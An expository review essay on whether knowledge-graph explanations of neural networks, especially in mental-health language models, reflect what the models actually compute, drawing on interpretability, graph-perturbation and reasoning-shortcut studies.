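Researchers who use sparse autoencoders end up studying a second network that only approximates the original. They accepted this drawback because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, superposition, was that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons when they have more concepts than neurons.

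*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Most apparent mixtures come from a neuron's job gradually extending to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on what counts as one job.

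Two technical studies followed in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examined another Qwen model, which sends each piece of text to a few specialised groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those groups raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, though using random text for comparison made the task easier.

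*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. If this holds up, researchers could read much of a model's domain knowledge without a sparse autoencoder or an added knowledge graph.

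Reading all of it would still be an enormous job. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models and found that larger models need more neurons for each piece of text, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Nobody could read an explanation with 286,000 parts, even if every part had a clear label. The news report also quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand under 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

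### Labelling neurons from background knowledge

Pascal Hitzler's group at Kansas State University comes closest to joining the two approaches. Hitzler, like Sheth, has a background in the semantic web, but his group leaves the network as it is and uses structured knowledge to describe it. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account.

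The researchers studied a network trained to recognise types of scene in photographs from ADE20K, a collection of more than 27,000 images in which people have marked the objects. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024), an earlier paper from the group, says that the network is ResNet50V2 and that the neurons studied are in its last hidden layer. For each neuron, a logical reasoning program compares images that activate it with images that don't. The program then searches a hierarchy of about two million classes, derived from Wikipedia, for a description that fits the first set but not the second. This description becomes the neuron's proposed label, such as "sky", which the researchers check on new images.

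A neuron that fires for nearly every picture of the sky may also fire for rivers and skyscrapers. Dalal and colleagues therefore give each label an error margin, based on how often the neuron fires when the concept is missing. Suppose a "sky" neuron fires for 90 of 100 pictures with sky and for 60 of 100 without. It detects 90% of the skies, but only 90 of the 150 pictures that make it fire, or 60%, contain sky. The researchers checked their margins against images whose object labels had been improved by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job market.

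Anyone can follow the reasoning program's steps, which Dalal and colleagues consider its main advantage over using another neural network to write the labels. However, human judges found the concepts GPT-4 proposed as labels easier to understand than the program's, and labels written by people did best.

This work tests whether a given concept corresponds to anything in the hidden layer, a question Gaur and colleagues left open. But a label for what activates a neuron may miss the neuron's effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap give an example from Llama-3.1-8B. One neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, yet an automated description of its activations doesn't mention John. An ontology search over the same activations could miss this effect too.

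### Rudin's alternative, and the article's reception

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Gaur and colleagues cite her paper once, in their closing sentence, to support a call for benchmark datasets, but it is more relevant to their proposal than that citation suggests.

Schramm, Wehner and Schmid (2024), in *Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs*, build their survey on Rudin's distinction between models whose decision process people can follow and black boxes that a separate method explains from outside. An explanation of the first kind is faithful because it describes the model's own decision process, while one of the second kind isn't guaranteed to match that process. KiAS fits the first category fairly well. A deep network with a graph mixed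 into its layers doesn't, because its output still comes from millions of learned weights. Schramm and colleagues also note that people can't understand large graphs after conversion to embeddings, a step that deep infusion requires.

Rudin's argument therefore supports readable constraints much better than it supports infusing a deep network with knowledge. But following her advice could reduce performance on free text, because it would be hard to build a readable system that matched current language models on clinical interviews.

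Surveys have focused more on how the group classifies methods than on its argument about explanation. Dash and colleagues adopted the group's three levels of infusion. Schramm and colleagues sort systems by whether people can follow the model itself or need a separate explanation, so a deeply infused network could still count as a black box.

There is little sign of exchange with mechanistic researchers in either direction. Gaur and colleagues don't cite *Zoom In*, an early paper on tracing circuits of neurons, which Cammarata co-wrote and which appeared in 2020. They also don't list circuit analysis among their methods. Vaidyanathan and colleagues work on a very closely related subject but don't discuss knowledge infusion in their main review of related work. When they mention training a model on a medical ontology, they cite a 2017 system from another group.

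## Do knowledge-graph explanations reflect what the model computes?

A path through a knowledge graph can be true, relevant and easy to read even if the network reached its answer in some other way. Suppose a post mentions both insomnia and a manic episode. If the network answers that the writer has major depression, a program can search the small graph of mood disorders and return "insomnia is a symptom of major depression". If the network answers that the writer doesn't have it, the same program can return "manic episode rules out major depression". Both statements are true, and the program can find either one without looking inside the network. A graph with thousands of links would give it many more paths to choose from.

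This problem also affects explanations that don't use graphs, but it is serious for Sheth and his co-authors because they ask for faithful explanations without giving a way to measure faithfulness.

### Resemblance and use

Gaur and colleagues suggest calculating the distance "at the embedding level" between a hidden layer and a subgraph that holds the correct concepts, and printing the concepts the model is learning. This is the closest the article comes to a measure. A small distance would show that the layer resembles the subgraph, but the rest of the network might not use whatever makes them similar.

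An invented calculation shows how this could happen. Take the article's harder example, in which the writer complains that others insisted on a diagnosis of depression. Suppose that a layer holds three numbers for this post: 1 for "manic episode", 0.6 for "low mood" and 1 for the phrase "others insisted". The first two match the graph perfectly. The next layer then calculates

*score = 0 × manic episode + 0.5 × low mood − 0.8 × "others insisted"*

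which gives 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. The score is negative, so the network correctly answers that the writer doesn't have depression. An explanation that cites the manic episode would be medically sound, but setting "manic episode" to zero leaves the score at −0.5. Removing the phrase "others insisted" raises it to 0.3 and changes the answer. The network has learned that people who write this way tend to reject the diagnosis.

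A close match is even weaker evidence of what the model computes after deep infusion. Deep infusion either trains the layer to resemble the graph or adds the graph's numbers to it directly, so a match mostly shows that the infusion worked.

To find out whether the network uses a concept, a researcher has to change the concept and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. If the answer is "no" because a manic episode rules out major depression, then removing the manic episode from the post should push the answer towards "yes", and so should editing the graph to make manic episodes a feature of major depression. Editing an unrelated link, such as one about appetite, should make no difference. The model could have learned about mania from ordinary text, so changing the post tests only whether mania affects the answer, and editing the graph is needed to test whether the model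 relies on the graph.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) turns the first kind of test into a general measure for explanations that language models write. It changes one concept in a question, keeps everything else the same, and estimates the effect on the answer. It then compares these effects with how often the explanations mention each concept. A model would score badly if its explanations often mentioned a concept that barely affects its answers.

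Such tests can mislead in both directions. If two pieces of evidence are each sufficient for a model's answer, removing one may not change the answer even though the model uses both. And a model may fail on a heavily damaged graph only because its training data included nothing similar.

### Altering every link in the graph

Raman, Chan and colleagues ran a large-scale version of the graph test in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*. They posted the paper in October 2020, the same month *IEEE Internet Computing* accepted the article. They trained models with a knowledge graph, altered every link in the graph, and measured performance again without retraining. If the models followed meaningful paths as a person would, they should have lost the benefit of the graph when its links became nonsense.

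Two of the models, RN and MHGRN, answer multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge. They combine BERT's embedding of the text with an embedding of the ConceptNet paths that link concepts in the question to concepts in a possible answer. Their attention weights show which paths counted most, and developers present those paths as explanations.

Four of the alterations were simple, such as swapping the relations of two randomly chosen links. For the fifth, a second program learned by trial and error which false relations to insert. It could choose only from the least plausible relations, and its training rewarded it for keeping the model's accuracy high. In one case, "print is the antonym of handwritten" became "print does not desire handwritten". These are the results for RN:

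| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | 53.4% | 62.0% |
| Real graph | 56.9% | 66.8% |
| Relations swapped between links | 53.4% | 67.0% |
| Relations replaced by implausible ones | 53.4% | 66.8% |
| Links redirected to other concepts | 53.4% | 66.6% |
| All but ten links deleted | 52.2% | 66.8% |
| Optimised false relations | 55.2% | 67.3% |
| Graph embedding replaced by zeros | 53.1% | 64.8% |

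The optimised graph made little sense. On CommonsenseQA, a separate program that rates the plausibility of links gave it an average of 0.32, compared with 0.94 for the real graph. The optimised graph still kept about half of the real graph's benefit on CommonsenseQA and all of it on OpenBookQA. Results for MHGRN were similar, with its score falling from 57.2% to 55.5% on CommonsenseQA and from 68.0% to 67.7% on OpenBookQA.

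On OpenBookQA, RN was just as accurate after Raman and colleagues deleted all but ten of the graph's links, so it was very unlikely to be looking up facts in the graph. When they replaced the graph embedding with zeros, RN still kept 2.8 of the 4.8 points it had gained with the graph. Some of the gain may therefore come from training a larger network rather than from the graph's knowledge.

On CommonsenseQA, however, all four simple alterations removed the gain, which suggests that the model depended on the content of the links. The program that built the optimised graph received feedback on accuracy, so it may have found false relations that the model treats much like the true ones. This still counts against the explanations, because a model that gets similar help from "does not desire" and "is the antonym of" isn't using the relations as a person would. But it doesn't show that the model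 ignored the graph.

Raman and colleagues also tested two systems that recommend music and films. On the film data, one of them, RippleNet, had an AUC of 0.913 without a graph and 0.975 with one. Swapping the relations left the AUC at 0.975, but redirecting the links lowered it to 0.934. RippleNet evidently used the links between items but not the labels on those links. If it recommended a film "because it has the same director" as another, the label "director" would have had no effect on the recommendation, though the link between the two films might have.

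The explanations weren't very plausible either. Three people rated the paths that MHGRN weighted most heavily on questions it had answered correctly. With the real graph, usability (relevance to the question and answer) averaged 0.08 for CommonsenseQA and 0.11 for OpenBookQA, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the optimised graph, the averages were 0.12 and 0.10. The raters agreed only slightly, with a kappa of 0.19 (0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement). They also rated paths for the wrong answer choices, which may have lowered the scores.

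Raman and colleagues tested none of Sheth's systems. Scrambling KiAS's lexicon would probably change its output, since the lexicon directly affects which sentences it selects. Raman and colleagues also compared overall accuracy, so they can't tell whether the path shown for a particular question affected that answer.

### Language models that cite a graph

Developers now often put facts from a knowledge graph into a language model's prompt as text. This makes testing easier, because a researcher can edit the facts for one question without changing the model.

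*GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this for 4,028 questions. One example asks which currency is used in the country whose capital is Paris. The intact graph links Paris to France and France to the euro, but a model could also answer "euro" from memory. A second version of the graph removes a link needed to complete the path, so the correct choice becomes "insufficient information". A third replaces the euro with the French franc, which becomes the correct choice. Two more versions add distracting facts.

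When a Qwen3.5 model always received the graph, it chose the expected answer for 61% of the intact graphs, 55% of the cut ones and 42% of those with a swapped answer. A model that answered only from memory would rarely choose the swapped-in answer, so the graph clearly influenced many of the answers. But the model failed to follow the swapped graph more than half the time, though some of these failures must be ordinary mistakes, since it also got 39% of the intact cases wrong.

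Pham and colleagues then added notes to the prompt about which facts were relevant to the question. Accuracy rose from 63% to 69% on intact graphs but fell from 55% to 47% on cut ones. The facts left in the cut graphs were still true and relevant even though the decisive link was missing, and highlighting them seems to have encouraged the model to answer anyway. Someone who saw those facts listed as an explanation might make the same mistake. A separate check on whether the whole graph supported an answer raised accuracy on cut graphs to 68%, although about 99% of these graphs contained the word "Unknown", which may have revealed the cut.

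Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google either the right graph for a question or one belonging to another question. F1 measures an answer's overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1. When the prompt told the models to use only the supplied facts, F1 fell from 0.579 with the right graph to 0.005 with the wrong one. When they could also use their own knowledge, it fell from 0.627 to 0.231. Nearly all of the remaining score came from questions the model could answer without a graph, where F1 with the wrong graph was 0.551, compared with 0.006 on the other questions.

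This is good evidence that language models can depend on a graph, especially for facts they don't already know. It is weaker evidence that they follow the graph's paths, because replacing the whole graph usually removes the answer's name too, and a model might have been choosing a likely name from the list of facts. In medicine, the better models often know the answer already, and then a correct answer beside a correct path is little evidence of where the answer came from.

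Checking a model's citations doesn't show whether the model used them to reach its answer. Canedo reports "evidence faithfulness" of 0.914 for prompts with correct graphs, but this is the share of cited links that appear in the supplied graph. A model could recall the answer and then cite a link that fits. *KG-TRACES* (2025) has a model tag each claim as coming from the graph or as its own inference. The supplied paths supported 81.0% of the claims tagged as coming from the graph, but this doesn't show that the model used those paths either.

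Yash Saxena, a doctoral student of Manas Gaur, came to the same view, as Smith reports in *Interview with Yash Saxena* (2026). Saxena compared citations that a model generates with its answer to citations that a system adds afterwards. The later citations were more accurate in a human evaluation, although they couldn't have influenced the answers. Saxena concluded that a citation can support an answer without showing which information the model used.

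### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Some neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols or rules, do reason with their symbols. Typically, a network recognises concepts in the input and a logical program derives the answer from them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes how explanations from these systems can still be wrong because of "reasoning shortcuts", in which the system gives the right answer but the network has attached the wrong meaning to the concepts.

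Their main example is a self-driving car with the rule that it must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. During training, the network learns only whether the car should have stopped, and nobody labels the pedestrians and lights. It could end up with the two concepts reversed:

| Actual scene | Concepts the network reports | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, green light | Red light | Stop |
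| Red light, no pedestrian | Pedestrian | Stop |
| Pedestrian and red light | Pedestrian and red light | Stop |
| Neither | Neither | Go |

Every action is correct, so accuracy can't reveal the problem. But when the car stops for a pedestrian, it gives a red light as the reason. Now suppose engineers add a rule that lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. In an emergency with a pedestrian in front of it, the car detects a "red light" and no "pedestrian", and drives on.

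The same could happen with the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, whose total score is the sum of nine symptom ratings. A network trained only to match total scores could confuse insomnia with loss of appetite and still get every total right. Its explanation would then show the clinician the wrong symptom.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) formally defines a reasoning shortcut as a learned distribution *p(C | X)* of concepts *C* given input *X* that fits the training answers as well as possible but differs from the true distribution. Training doesn't favor the true concepts over the shortcut, so more examples of the same kind won't help. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) adds that shortcuts can arise whenever the rules allow the right answer to follow from the wrong concepts, even in systems with a layer that forces every output to obey the rules.

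Engineers can reduce reasoning shortcuts by labeling the concepts in some of the training data, which takes time and money. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules and describes a procedure that removes them by adding constraints. For the car, training on emergency scenes would help, because the emergency rule treats pedestrians and red lights differently.

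A shortcut can also pass part of the intervention test. If a researcher switches off the car's internal "red light" concept in the first scene, the car will go, as its explanation predicts. The explanation correctly describes the computation, even though it is wrong about the street. To catch the error, the researcher has to remove the pedestrian from the picture and see which concept disappears.

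### Reasons in the user's own terms

Sheth and his co-authors have a good reason to care less about the network's internal steps. In *Knowledge-intensive Language Understanding for Explainable AI*, Sheth, Gaur and colleagues (2021) argue that "system oriented explanations", such as the importance of single words, do little for experts or end users, who think in concepts, processes and tasks and don't want to understand the inner workings of an AI system. A teacher, for example, can act on "revise quadratic equations" but not on a list of activations. Psychiatrists also justify a diagnosis by citing symptoms and criteria rather than neurons, and their colleagues accept this.

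A year later, Sheth, Gaur and colleagues (2022), in *Process Knowledge-Infused AI*, called this user-level explainability. In one illustration, a network highlights important phrases in a post, and a program looks them up in SNOMED-CT and arranges the related clinical concepts in a tree. A clinician would find the tree much easier to use than the highlighted words. But the program builds the tree outside the network, so it can't show that the network used those concepts. The paper's proposed measures cover unsafe wording, the logical order of questions and disagreement between human labellers, but none compares an explanation with the model's computation.

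This reply changes the goal from explaining the model to justifying its answer. But another goal in the 2021 paper is for users to trust the system's decision-making process and its adherence to guidelines, and whether a system followed a guideline depends on what it computed. A user-level explanation can therefore leave out the neurons, but the concepts it names must have affected the answer.

### Rules that determine the output

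The most direct reply to the objection is to make the knowledge a hard constraint. Sheth and colleagues give the example of the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a sequence of yes-or-no questions that works much like a flow chart. If a program has to follow the chart to reach a severity level, the path it takes is the actual reason for the result. Changing an answer along the way will change the result whenever the chart's rules require it.

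A system can consult a knowledge graph without the graph determining its answer. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes answers that come entirely from running a query on the graph, answers that a language model chooses from partial results, and answers from the model's memory. Only running the query guarantees that the path through the graph produced the answer. Deep infusion doesn't guarantee this, because its knowledge-aware loss makes a layer more similar to the graph but doesn't force the output to follow the graph.

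Even with a hard constraint, a network usually has to decide whether a person's words mean "yes" to a question on the scale. That step can still be a black box and contain a reasoning shortcut.

*NeuroSymbolic Knowledge-Grounded Planning and Reasoning in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Sheth and Khandelwal, 2025) describes a design in which a language model drafts a plan and symbolic programs check it against rules from a knowledge graph. The programs flag violations and go back and forth with the model until the plan complies. If a plan is rejected, the rule it violates is the true reason for the rejection. When a plan passes, the user knows that it complies with the rules but not why the model proposed it.

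An expert can also use a graph to check a conclusion, regardless of how the system reached it. If a patient has had a manic episode and the diagnostic criteria exclude major depression for that reason, then ruling out major depression is correct even if the network reached that answer by chance. The clinician may not need a faithful explanation for that one decision. This check works only if the path through the graph is complete and the system has interpreted the patient's information correctly. The insomnia path is true but doesn't establish depression, and the link between PTSD and anxiety led KiAS to produce a false summary.

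A clinician who checks one answer also learns little about whether the model will be right about the next patient. The hypothetical network that relied on "others insisted" would get the first case right but could fail on someone who describes the same kind of manic episode in different words. Two of the article's aims, uncovering bias and confirming that a model uses the knowledge it was given, require evidence about what the model computes.

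Sheth and Gaur haven't given up the original claim. Their 2026 textbook includes their chapter *Knowledge Graphs for Explainability and Interpretability* (Gaur and Sheth, 2026). But there is also more emphasis on where information comes from. In a dissertation supervised by Sheth, Yip (2026) describes language models as "largely black-box systems" whose outputs often lack provenance, and offers a framework for building and maintaining knowledge graphs. In Gaur's group, Saxena plans to trace the evidence behind individual claims from the original source to the finished answer.
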